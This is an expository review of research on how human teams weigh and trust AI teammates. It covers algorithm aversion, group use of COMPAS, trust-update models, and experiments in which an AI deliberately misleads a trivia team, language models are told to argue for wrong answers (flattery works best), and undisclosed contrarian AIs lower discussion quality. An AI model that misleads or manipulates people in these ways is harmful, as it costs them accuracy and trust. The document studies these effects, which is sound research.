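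The experiment made expertise unusually easy to find. The experimenters deliberately varied the quality of the plots, and each estimate showed how far off a person was, which is more informative than learning that they got a trivia question wrong. The limit of three also forced people to choose, whereas someone dividing chips can avoid a ranking by giving everyone 25. Unfollowing a stranger online is also probably less awkward than overruling one's only partner. These features may explain why visible scores had so much more effect here than in the pairs that Mahmoodi and colleagues studied. The correlations of 0.62 and 0.35 therefore can't be compared directly as measures of how well people recognised expertise.

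The number of followers a member has is also an imperfect sign of how accurate they are alone. Only 60% of the members who were best before seeing others' guesses were still the best afterwards. A scoreboard based on final guesses would give some credit to people who were good at copying. Concentrating influence on a few members also doesn't always help the group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that the effect also depends on how the members' first estimates are distributed.

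Feedback is thus the most reliable aid to recognising expertise, and it works best when people can see everyone's results. Wide gaps in skill and long records also make the better members easier to spot, although neither was enough to make Mahmoodi's pairs give each other the right weight. Trivia teams find it harder because their members often differ little in skill and stop revising their views of each other early. In the 31 teams, influence changed little after the fourth survey, when members had seen only 20 questions, too few to reliably tell a player who gets 60% right from one who gets 45%. The teams that Musaffar and colleagues studied had only 25 questions and also had to keep track of an AI, and they did not learn to tell their best human player from their worst.

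## How much influence does an AI get before the team knows its record?

A team that has just met an AI assistant has no record to judge it by, so the AI's initial influence depends on what the team's members expect. Those expectations can persist despite a good deal of evidence. Suppose a team expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had already watched the AI answer ten questions. If the AI is right only half the time, the team's estimate will typically still be 60% after 20 questions, most of the way through a 25-round game.

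Findings differ on how much influence an unfamiliar AI gets, partly because some researchers ask people how much they trust it, while others record whether people follow its advice.

### One person and an algorithm

Research on individuals has produced two opposite findings, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, 2023). Logg, Minson and Moore reported the second in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), a series of six experiments. In the basic version, people estimated a number, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Such experiments usually measure influence by how far people move towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first estimate. People gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a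 person.

The preference for the algorithm was weaker among people with expertise in forecasting and when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. A new AI on a team might therefore reduce teammates' influence on a person more than it reduces that person's reliance on their own opinion. Algorithm appreciation and aversion can both occur if people favour an algorithm at first and turn against it once they see it make mistakes.

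The difficulty of the task also affects how much influence an AI gets. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult* (2021), Bogert, Schecter and Watson ran three online experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated how many people were in photographs of crowds. As the task got harder, participants relied more on an algorithm's advice relative to other people's.

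That makes sense if hard questions reduce the algorithm's accuracy less than people's. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time on four-option questions and an AI 75%. By the log-odds formula, the person should give the AI an influence of 0.59 out of 1. If harder questions cut the person's accuracy to 40% and leave the AI's unchanged, the AI's share should rise to 0.76. But if the AI's accuracy also falls, to 50%, its share should be 0.61, almost the same as before. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's record can't tell these two cases apart. The participants in these experiments also worked alone, so the pattern may not hold in three-person teams, whose members can consult one another.

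### Do groups follow an AI more than individuals do?

Chiang and colleagues compared individuals with groups of three in an experiment with 326 online workers. Participants read a short profile of a criminal defendant and predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Next to the profile they saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program that many US states have used. Groups discussed each case in a chat until all three members agreed.

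Groups agreed with COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. In the chats, people used the program's prediction as a reference point for their first opinion and as a tiebreaker when they disagreed. Groups also gave the program more credit for correct decisions. They did not defer to it blindly, though, and were more confident than individuals when they overruled a wrong prediction.

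Each participant had first worked through eight practice cases alone and learned the outcome of each. COMPAS got five of the eight right. Flipping a coin would get at least five right 36% of the time, so a careful participant would have learned very little about its accuracy. How much people relied on COMPAS must have depended heavily on what they already thought of such programs.

Groups can agree with the program more often than individuals do even if no member gives it more influence. If each of three people, working alone, would agree with COMPAS on 70% of cases, independently of the others, then going with their majority will lead them to agree with it on 78%. If they instead let the program settle every case on which they are split, they will agree with it on 97%. Majority voting amplifies whatever most people would do alone, so if more than half would follow a wrong prediction, the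 group is even more likely to follow it.

The same arithmetic shows why following COMPAS more often hardly affected accuracy. COMPAS was right on 57% of the profiles in the experiment. If people follow it equally often whether it is right or wrong, raising agreement from 70% to 78% increases their accuracy from 52.7% to 53.8%, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

Agreement is also weak evidence of influence here, because people saw the program's prediction before answering themselves. Differences between the groups give a hint about its influence. In an earlier session, Chiang and colleagues had recorded how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affected each person's predictions without the AI. Groups whose members differed more in this respect relied on COMPAS less, but they were no more accurate.

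Foster and Coovert had already found in 2000 that both true and false recommendations from a simulated agent could sway a group of students, according to *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

### An AI with an equal vote

Zheng and colleagues went further and gave an AI the same formal rights as the people. Ten pairs of English teachers in China each worked with an AI to rank three student essays for a prize. Everyone reviewed the essays for 15 minutes, presented a ranking, discussed the rankings for up to 15 minutes and then voted, with the majority deciding each place. A model trained on human-graded essays produced the AI's scores and picked out sentences to justify them. A researcher behind the scenes decided when the AI spoke and chose its replies and questions from a fixed set.

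An equal vote doesn't guarantee equal influence. If both teachers put the same essay first, the AI's vote changes nothing. If they disagree, the AI can break the tie by siding with one of them. It has to change a teacher's mind to have any more influence than that.

The teachers valued the AI's opinion and thought it could make the ranking fairer and more objective, but it played a secondary role because it couldn't follow the discussion closely or build on what they had said. It could change its vote only on essays whose order it was already unsure about, and only if both teachers agreed. In the averaging model of opinion change, a member who never changes their opinion eventually brings everyone else to it. But these teachers seem to have given less weight to a member that didn't respond to them, which the averaging model can't represent because it keeps the weight of each member's opinion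 fixed.

In pilot sessions, students also complained that the AI sounded aggressive and that its conclusions came across like a "reference answer". The researchers then had it express uncertainty whenever its scores for two essays were too close to separate. An AI's tone may therefore affect its influence before anyone knows how accurate it is, as a confident manner does among people.

The study had only ten groups and no comparison condition, so it gives better evidence of why teachers held back than of how much. Its explanation also depends on the technology. Language models can now follow a conversation and revise an answer when someone objects, which removes much of the obstacle these teachers described.

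### Trust in teams of two and three

Several researchers have asked people directly how much they trust an AI teammate. In *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), Georganta and Ulfert had students design a fitness app by chat, in 247 teams of two and 106 teams of three. Each member held facts that the others lacked. In just under half of the teams, the members believed their software developer was an AI, but it was another student who had practised writing in the clear, unemotional style people expect of a chatbot. The developers in the other teams had the same training, so the main difference was what their teammates believed about them.

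In teams of two, people rated their trust in the developer's competence and reliability at 3.95 out of 5 when they thought the developer was an AI, and 4.25 when they thought it was a person. In teams of three, the ratings were 3.93 and 3.95. The smaller gap in teams of three doesn't necessarily mean that a second human teammate removes people's distrust of the AI.

The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The gap between the ratings shrank by 0.28 points from one study to the other, but the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 0.16 for that change. The change is therefore less than two standard errors and could be chance. The gap in emotional trust, which covers closeness and care, grew instead. The AI was 0.11 points behind in teams of two and 0.23 points behind in teams of three, although neither gap was statistically significant. Georganta and Ulfert also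 ran the studies separately, with students from a German university in the first and from a German and a Dutch university in the second. They assigned people at random to a human or an AI teammate, but not to a team size.

*You, Me, and the AI* proposes that people's trust in an AI depends on how trustworthy a human teammate finds it and how that teammate treats it. If so, a teammate could lower people's trust in the AI as easily as raise it.

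Findings also differ on which kind of trust suffers. In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, 127 people who imagined a new member joining their team reported less emotional trust in an AI than in a person, but no less trust in its competence. The teams of two who designed the app showed the reverse. People who only imagine an AI may assume it is competent, whereas the app designers had exchanged messages with theirs. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that people may expect more of an AI than of a person, and so be disappointed once they work with it.

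Lower ratings don't necessarily mean less influence. The people who imagined a new teammate rated the AI and the person differently, but showed no difference in trust behaviours, although in an imagined scenario those behaviours can only reflect what people expect to do. The app teams provide better evidence. They scored points by using facts that only one member held, and in teams of two, the supposed AI held half of those facts, so ignoring it would have lowered their score. But in both studies, teams that believed they had an AI did about as well as teams that didn't.

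### When the AI holds part of the information

So far the AI has contributed an answer that people could accept or reject. It can also contribute facts, which a team may treat differently from an answer. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, studied this with a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone has point to the wrong option, while those scattered among individual members point to the right one.

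The 81 teams of students had to choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But everyone had read about all the other candidates' strengths, all of Gamma's weaknesses and only one of Gamma's strengths. To see that Gamma was best, members had to pool what they had read separately.

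Some teams could consult Alex, a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. In one condition, Alex had all the facts and recommended Gamma. In another, Alex replaced the third member, had only that member's facts and recommended one of the weaker candidates. The researchers did not tell teams how much information Alex had.

| Team | Chose the best candidate | Followed Alex's recommendation | Trust in Alex, out of 5 |
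|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 28% | – | – |
| Three people and a fully informed Alex | 68% | 79% | 3.47 |
| Two people and a partly informed Alex | 29% | 41% | 3.21 |

The fully informed Alex had influence, since teams with it chose Gamma 40 percentage points more often than teams without an AI. Among teams without an AI, nearly every one that chose correctly had a member who favoured Gamma before the discussion. Among teams with the fully informed Alex, early support for Gamma did not predict which ones chose correctly.

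Deference was only one reason for this. Members could ask Alex for the facts about each candidate and compare them with what they remembered reading, and 82% of the teams that obtained all the facts from Alex chose Gamma. Being able to check Alex's facts may also explain why this result conflicts with the COMPAS experiment, in which groups followed good and bad advice alike. COMPAS gave only a prediction, and groups could not tell from a defendant's profile whether it was right.

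The partly informed Alex gave bad advice, which 13 of the 22 such teams in the recorded discussions rejected and nine followed. But only eight of all 28 teams in this condition found Gamma, so at least five teams rejected Alex's candidate and then chose another wrong one. The teams needed the facts that only Alex had. They asked for those facts repeatedly and discussed them more than any others, but did not use them to correct their original preferences. All eight successful teams had a member who favoured Gamma from the start.

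An influence matrix can't describe this case well because it gives each member a single share of influence. Here the AI's facts deserved a lot of weight and its answer almost none.

Zercher and colleagues think teams grew suspicious because nobody could confirm what the partly informed Alex told them. With the fully informed Alex, at least one person in the team had read each fact. This is an interpretation of the recordings, and the two conditions also differed in team size and in whether the recommendation was correct. Any of these differences could have made teams less willing to follow Alex.

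Trust ratings differed by only a quarter of a point between the two versions of Alex, but the share of teams that followed its recommendation fell by almost half.

### Does it matter whether people know it is an AI?

To find out whether the label "AI" affects influence, researchers have to change the label and keep everything else the same. Logg and colleagues did this with individuals and found that the algorithm label made advice more influential. Georganta and Ulfert came close with teams by having a trained student play the developer with or without the AI label, but they measured trust and team performance rather than each member's influence.

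Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied how an undisclosed AI affects a group. They put 905 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. For 627 of them, one or both of the other members were AIs. Every member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers did not mention that any might be an AI. They instructed each AI to be either supportive or contrarian.

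People had limited success in spotting the AIs, but contrarian AIs still lowered the quality of the discussion and people's psychological safety, or how comfortable they felt speaking up. Supportive AIs improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each person could tell AIs from humans.

An AI can therefore change how a group works without being labeled as an AI. But the experiment can't show what the label would have added, because no group learned about its AIs until the end. Psychological safety and discussion quality also don't measure influence. Someone might resent a contrarian Kevin and still adopt his ranking of the survival gear. A direct test would give teams identical AI answers under a human label and an AI label, and record whose answers people switched to.

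The result would probably depend on when researchers ran such a test, because people's expectations change with the systems they use. The groups described here worked with a risk-assessment program, an essay grader with scripted replies and a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. People who now use far more capable models every day may give an unfamiliar AI more influence at the start, or less if they have often caught those models making confident mistakes.

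## How quickly do teams stop trusting an AI that gives wrong answers?

After a few rounds of feedback, team members can judge an AI by its record as well as by their earlier expectations. In the trivia experiment that included the Hertfordshire round, the AI's record was good at first and then got worse. Musaffar and colleagues first presented the experiment at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and published a revised version at the main conference in 2026.

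### Twenty-five rounds of trivia

Each of the 25 teams began a round by choosing an easy, medium or hard question. The three players each answered it alone and rated their confidence. Then they saw the AI's answer, discussed the question in a chat and staked their points on team members. Finally, they saw the correct answer and the team's score, which was the total staked on members who had been right.

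Musaffar and colleagues told the players that they would have to form an opinion of the AI, but not that it would later mislead them. The AI was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds, then misled the team at chosen moments in the last 15. The researchers used two versions of the misleading AI, one with 13 teams and the other with 12.

At first the AI was much better than the people. Averaged over the three levels of difficulty, the published accuracies come to about 42% in the first ten rounds and 45% in the last 15. (These figures seem to leave out some of the teams, because the questions counted add up to 375, which is enough for 15 teams but not for 25.)

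| | 13-team version | 12-team version |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the AI's answer | Clear downward trend (p < 0.001) | Weak downward trend |
| Team score in the last 15 rounds | Lower (p < 0.01) | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.12) |

Musaffar and colleagues conclude that teams "quickly learn to distrust the AI assistant", although the teams did not learn which human players to trust. To measure the harm, the researchers compared each team's score in the last 15 rounds with the score predicted from its first ten. An unofficial summary of their 2026 paper, on the website Paper Notes, puts the losses at 24% for the 13 teams and 15% for the 12. The second result is inconclusive because 12 teams are too few to rule out a real loss of 15%, which would be large enough to matter. It therefore doesn't show that the AI was harmless.

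### Was it quick?

The word "quickly" is hard to check. The p-value for the 13 teams shows that their points almost certainly trended downward, but not how steeply. Musaffar and colleagues also don't say in the text which rounds the trend line covers. If it covers all 25, a sudden drop when the AI began to mislead the team could produce much the same line as a slow decline throughout the game. If it covers only the last 15, it describes how fast the players turned away from the AI after it changed. According to the unofficial summary, trust in the AI rose during the first ten rounds and fell only afterwards. If so, a line through the whole game would understate how fast the teams reacted.

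Players who know the answer will back it whoever gives it, so some of the fall may not reflect distrust. Suppose a player knows the answer to 40% of the questions and puts all their points on it, and on the rest always puts half their points on the AI's option. While the AI is right 75% of the time, its options get 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 60% of this player's points. If its accuracy drops to 35%, they get 44%, even though the player's opinion of the AI hasn't changed. The best evidence of distrust would come from questions that nobody on the team could answer, because players would have little except the AI's record to judge it by.

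The experiment also had no teams whose AI stayed reliable for all 25 rounds. Any AI might lose points over time as the novelty wears off, or as three students who have been joking in a chat for half an hour start to prefer one another's answers. The 12-team version is a partial check on this, since such a decline should have affected both versions and the trend was clear in only one. But Musaffar and colleagues report no test of whether the two trends differ, and with so few teams, one trend can easily be clear and the other weak by chance.

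The researchers write in their discussion that the players' realization that the AI is unreliable "comes too late, only after significant harm has already occurred". The players may still have learned quickly, because the unreliable period lasted only 15 rounds. The AI had also built up a good record before then. Suppose it was right in 35% of the later rounds. A team that counted every round equally would still estimate its accuracy at 55% after ten of those rounds, and at 51% when the game ended. Both figures are higher than the average player's accuracy, so such a team would never have reason to rank the AI below its human members. To stop trusting the AI in time, a team has to give earlier rounds less weight, count failures more heavily than successes, or suspect that the AI has changed.

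The drop in score is weaker evidence of slow learning than it seems, because a team that lost a good adviser would score less however fast it reacted. A team that divided its points equally would earn about half the available points in the early rounds, when the AI is right 75% of the time and the players 42%. If it dropped the AI as soon as the AI changed and divided its points among three players who are right 45% of the time, it would earn 45%, or about 12% less than before. That is half of the larger reported loss and most of the smaller one. Real teams don't divide their points equally, so this estimate is rough. To measure the harm done by late distrust, researchers would need to compare these teams with others that had no AI in the last 15 rounds.

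Musaffar and colleagues also had four language models stake points on the same games. The models couldn't see the questions, but they had the players' answers and chat, and a record of who had been right in earlier rounds. They were also told that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. All four still scored significantly less once the AI began to mislead the team, so poor memory and the lack of a warning can't fully explain the students' losses.

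### More weight on hard questions

Players gave the AI more weight on hard questions than on easy ones. Musaffar and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on the AI when questions are hard. They note that Bogert and colleagues found the same pattern among people working alone, but believe they are the first to observe it in teams.

Players probably didn't rely on the AI too much in the first ten rounds, when they got 55% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones right. If the AI was right 75% of the time at both levels, the log-odds formula for four options would give it a 0.36 share of the influence on easy questions and 0.58 on hard ones. Relying on the AI for hard questions became harmful only once it started to mislead the team, because players are least able to notice wrong answers to hard questions.

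The teams also chose the difficulty. Teams that trusted the AI may have picked hard questions more often because they expected it to help. If so, trust was a cause of the hard questions as well as a result of them. Assigning the difficulty at random would settle this.

### A comparison with an AI that stays reliable

Research on one person with one AI provides the comparison that the team experiment lacks. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-option questions on topics such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the model argued for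 the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them, or in none. The fifth conversation showed how much influence the model still had.

| | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer each time | 67% followed it | 21% followed it |
| People got no feedback | 38% followed it | 48% followed it |

With feedback, people needed only a handful of conversations to tell the two AIs apart. Jones and colleagues also report that people tended to rely on the AI heavily from the start, rather than gradually coming to trust the helpful model, and relied on it less only after they had evidence that it was wrong. People with a reliable AI had just as many conversations, so this is much better evidence than the trivia game that errors, and not the passing of time, cause people to rely on an AI less.

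The students also reacted faster than one would expect of people with firm beliefs. Someone who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, should still put its accuracy at 57% after four straight errors. On a two-option question, that is slightly better than guessing. The students who followed such an AI only about a fifth of the time must either have held their first impression loosely or taken the errors very seriously.

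An AI that is wrong every time is easy to spot, though. The trivia AI gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, so Jones's mixed condition, in which the AI was right half the time, is the closer comparison. The results there were less clear. In the fifth conversation, the helpful AI, which had always been right, shifted people's confidence about 14 points further than the mixed AI did (p = 0.026). The mixed AI shifted it about 11 points further than the AI that had always been wrong, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.17). With about 40 people in each group, differences between the mixed AI and either of the others were harder to detect reliably than the difference between the always-right and always-wrong AIs.

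The second row of the table shows that without feedback, people followed the AI that had always misled them at least as often as the one that had always helped. This is partly because Jones and colleagues had picked questions that people find misleading. The 90 students who tried them beforehand got only 47% right. A person with that accuracy would agree on 47% of the questions with an AI that is always right, and on 53% with one that is always wrong. Someone who judged each AI by how often it matched their own answers would therefore slightly prefer the one that is always wrong.

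Musaffar's teams always learned the correct answer within minutes. Their speed is therefore closer to the best case than to what one would expect of a team that learns months later, or never, whether it hired the right person. The researchers also note this limit in their own work, since real tasks often have delayed feedback and ambiguous outcomes.

### Does a failure count for more than a success?

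People in Jones's experiments reacted to the AI's failures more than to its successes. That looks like a bias, but it is what an unbiased person with high expectations would do. Suppose someone estimates an adviser's accuracy at *m*, with as much confidence as if they had seen *n* answers. One more answer changes the estimate as follows:

- a success raises it by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1)
- a failure lowers it by *m*/(*n* + 1)

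A failure therefore moves the estimate *m*/(1 − *m*) times as far as a success. If people expect the AI to be right 80% of the time, the ratio is four. With *n* at ten, a success then raises the estimate by 1.8 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 7.3. If they expect the AI to be right half the time, both changes are 4.5 points.

Musaffar and colleagues suggest that this may be why teams revised their opinion of the AI faster than their opinion of one another. The students may have arrived with high expectations from using products such as ChatGPT, so the AI's wrong answers would have fallen well short of what they expected. To show that people count failures too heavily, researchers would have to measure people's expectations beforehand and then find a reaction larger than the formula gives.

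In one experiment, people reacted too little to an AI's errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. The auction rules made it best to bid what they thought the chance was worth. For someone who cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, the best bid was $0.50 times the tool's success rate.

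| Failures in ten attempts | Bid that matches the tool's record | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Each additional failure should have lowered the bids by 5 cents, but it lowered them by about 1.5. People who saw a nearly perfect tool bid far less than its record justified, while those who saw a poor one bid almost the right amount. Part of the underbidding may reflect caution with money. Participants also had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves, and may have doubted their ability to do so. Such doubt could lower all the bids, but it doesn't easily explain why they differed so little between good and poor tools.

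Participants may have found the failures easy to dismiss because they watched the tool fail on someone else's request and lost nothing themselves. In the trivia game, by contrast, players who backed the AI when it was wrong saw immediately what they had lost.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Musaffar and colleagues' other explanation for the fall in points is that people lose a lot of trust in an AI that gets an easy question wrong. They did not test this by comparing what players did after easy and hard errors. Reacting this way is reasonable if questions that are easy for people are also easy for a good AI, because an easy error is then stronger evidence that the AI is poor. Suppose a good AI gets 95% of easy questions right and 65% of hard ones, while a poor AI gets 60% and 45%. The poor AI is then eight times as likely as the good one to get an easy question wrong, but only 1.6 times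 as likely to get a hard one wrong.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, citing two earlier experiments in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at something described as easy. To test this, they varied whether the tool failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Average bids were $0.23 after failures on easy diagrams and $0.25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

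The margin of error includes a real effect of up to about 3 cents, which is as much as two additional failures reduced what people would pay to use the tool. What people reported about AI in general also showed a small sign of the expected pattern, as their belief that AI would help them perform better fell significantly further after easy failures than after hard ones (p = 0.036). So easy errors may damage people's opinion of AI without changing what they will pay to use it, which would be another case where trust falls but reliance does not.

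A three-node diagram and a seven-node one also differ little in difficulty, and neither is hard for a person with a pencil. An AI's mistake is much more conspicuous when it misplaces a capital city in front of three students who all know where it is. On an easy question, the players can see the error before anyone reveals the answer, and they may talk about it in the chat. Easy errors could therefore matter more in teams, but no experiment described here compares the effects of easy and hard errors on a team.

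Anthis and colleagues suggest that an AI's predictability may matter more than whether it fails at the same things people do. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what to expect. If so, a team might forgive an AI for failing on easy geography questions if it failed on all of them, since the players would know when to ignore it.

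### Early errors and late ones

The order of an AI's errors strongly affects how accurate it seems to someone who remembers recent rounds better, though it should make no difference to someone who simply counts the errors. Suppose a player gives each round 80% of the weight of the round after it, and an AI gets five out of ten questions right. The player will estimate the AI's accuracy at 75% if the five errors came first and 25% if they came last.

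A person who sees an AI fail at the start may stop paying attention to it and so miss the evidence that it has improved. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) lists the order in which errors occur as one influence on over-reliance, but doesn't say how large the effect is.

We can't tell how quickly teams stop trusting an AI from the experiments with the most detail on timing. The trivia AI made its most damaging errors after ten good rounds, while the consistently unhelpful AI in Jones's experiments was wrong from the first conversation. Reliance fell in both cases, but the people, the tasks and the number of errors were all different. A direct test would show two sets of teams the same number of right and wrong answers in opposite orders. Anthis and colleagues came close to this by showing half of their participants the easiest diagrams first and the other half the hardest first. This changed when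 the failures appeared, but they used the order only as a control when analysing the bids.

### Can an AI win trust back?

The trivia AI never became reliable again, so the experiment cannot show whether the teams would have trusted it again. By the formula above, they should have done so fairly soon after a single error. A person who expects 80% accuracy needs four successes in a row to return to that estimate after one failure, and 40 after ten failures.

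A study of chatbots suggests that people forgive isolated mistakes. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that trust grew so fast while an AI was being helpful that many participants trusted it more after an interaction in which it made a mistake than they had before the interaction. That is reasonable if the AI gave enough good answers to outweigh the bad one, but people may also have liked the conversation and taken little notice of the error. The finding is about reported trust, so it doesn't show whether people went on to take the AI's advice.

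The kind of mistake seems to matter too. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) tested different ways for a chatbot to apologise and sorted the comments people made after it had erred. After a hallucination, in which a chatbot makes something up, about 18% of comments expressed a complete or lasting loss of trust, compared with 9% after an ordinary factual error. Slightly more of the comments about hallucinations, 20%, made trust depend on the chatbot's future performance. The study also found that 14% expressed a belief that the AI could improve. These people seem willing to trust the chatbot again, although such comments are weak evidence of what people will do when points or money are at stake.

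An AI may have a harder time regaining trust than a person. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that people interpret a colleague's mistake using the colleague's reputation, role and accountability. AI systems mostly lack these, so their unexpected failures are harder to interpret. Colleagues can put a doctor's wrong answer at the end of a night shift down to tiredness, but a player whose AI has just named the wrong county can't tell whether the error is a one-off or the AI is unreliable on English geography in general.

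Chen and colleagues add that people generally keep working with a capable partner who sometimes errs, but withdraw rapidly if they suspect deception. This is a summary of research on people, in a position paper that grew out of a workshop. It complicates the trivia result, because the AI in that study was misleading its team. Any players who suspected this would have reacted more strongly than to honest mistakes, so teams whose AI is merely unreliable may take longer to give up on it.

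Recovery of trust also depends on whether the team still sees the AI's answers. In the trivia game, the AI's answer appeared every round, so players who had stopped backing it could still notice when it was right. The teams that Gor and colleagues studied could mute an AI for the rest of a game, and it could then no longer regain their trust by buzzing in with correct answers.

### Are people harder on machines?

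In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the idea of algorithm aversion, after finding that people penalised algorithms for errors that they forgave in humans. *Human aversion?* (2025) attributes this partly to a belief that people intuitively notice aspects of a situation that a machine misses. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises a 2021 paper by Renier and colleagues as showing that people often assume algorithms perform almost perfectly but lose trust in them faster after errors, however serious the error is.

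High expectations could produce this result without any hostility to machines. If a person expects an algorithm to be right 80% of the time and a colleague half the time, and holds both beliefs as firmly as if they had seen ten answers from each, one error lowers their estimate of the algorithm's accuracy by 7.3 percentage points and of the colleague's by 4.5. The person still thinks the algorithm is the better of the two. People would be applying a double standard only if they reacted more strongly to the algorithm's error after starting with the same expectations of both.

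The trivia teams turned against the AI without changing their minds much about one another. This isn't necessarily another example of prejudice, because only the AI had got worse, and a team with no prejudice would also have moved its points away from it.

Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers more directly in their fourth experiment. Some people discussed the questions with a language model and others with another participant, and the adviser had been right either every time or half the time. Compared with a perfect record, a mixed one reduced people's reliance on the model more than their reliance on the human, as Dietvorst's work would lead one to expect. People still followed the model more overall, 83% of the time compared with 65% for the human.

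The comparison doesn't separate the effect of whether the adviser was a human or an AI from the effect of how well it argued. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an answer chosen for them, and at least one defended the right answer with mistaken reasoning. A language model can produce a fluent case for almost any answer within seconds. In the third experiment, conversations with the model were substantially more persuasive than a single line stating its recommended answer, so part of its lead over the human advisers probably came from its arguments. Those arguments didn't have to be correct. The model had an advantage when arguing for the truth only if people had already been confident in their own answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success for any adviser.

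## Which models predict how influence shifts from round to round?

Models of influence describe two separate processes. While a team discusses a question, members' opinions change, but the influence they give one another stays fixed. After they learn the answer, they adjust that influence for the next question. Researchers have good models of the discussion but have had much less success predicting how a member's track record changes their influence.

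### How opinions move within a discussion

DeGroot's averaging model, which dates from 1974, fits into one line in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025):

*x*(*k* + 1) = *W x*(*k*),

where *x*(*k*) lists the members' opinions after *k* steps of discussion, and *W* is the influence matrix. An opinion could be the probability that someone gives to Hertfordshire.

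In Friedkin and Johnsen's version, the weight a person gives their own opinion also determines how strongly they hold to their first opinion, so an AI that never changes its answer doesn't win everyone over completely.

The invented influence matrix for the Hertfordshire round shows how much difference this makes. Players 1, 2 and 3 gave the AI direct shares of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60. If they talk until their opinions settle, the AI's answer makes up 48%, 41% and 75% of their final opinions, compared with 100% for all three in DeGroot's model. The AI's share barely rises for Player 2, who keeps a share of 0.40 for themselves. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a more general version with a separate number for each person's openness to influence.

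In their 2022 review, Askarisichani and colleagues call this the only model, to their knowledge, whose predictions of opinion change have held up in a sustained line of experiments on people. Friedkin co-wrote the review, and the experiments include several by him and his co-authors. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), which adapts the model to AI-altered messages, also cites human experiments and real-world data that support the model.

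A language model's opinions can also shift during a discussion, in which case the matrix needs a row for the AI. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed both models closely, while those running on Mistral Large followed them least well. How well a fixed row describes an AI may therefore depend on the language model it runs on.

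Both models take the influence matrix as given. One extension in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* links successive discussions by having people start each one with the opinions they held at the end of the last. That suits a committee that keeps returning to the same issue. In a trivia game, players' opinions about one question don't help with the next, but what they have learned about one another carries over.

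### How a track record becomes trust

The model behind much of the work on AI teammates comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. It represents a person's trust in a machine by a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1. In the simplified form that Musaffar and colleagues use, trust after *n*ₛ successes and *n*_f failures follows

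Beta(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ, 1 + *w*_f*n*_f),

where *w*ₛ and *w*_f are the person's sensitivities to success and failure. The average of this distribution is

(1 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ)/(2 + *w*ₛ*n*ₛ + *w*_f*n*_f).

If both sensitivities are 1, this is the machine's record with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. With other values, trust can stay far from the machine's accuracy however long the record is. For a machine that is right with a constant probability *r*, trust settles at

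*rw*ₛ/(*rw*ₛ + (1 − *r*)*w*_f).

Someone who counts failures three times as heavily as successes will end up with a trust of 0.50 in a machine that is right 75% of the time.

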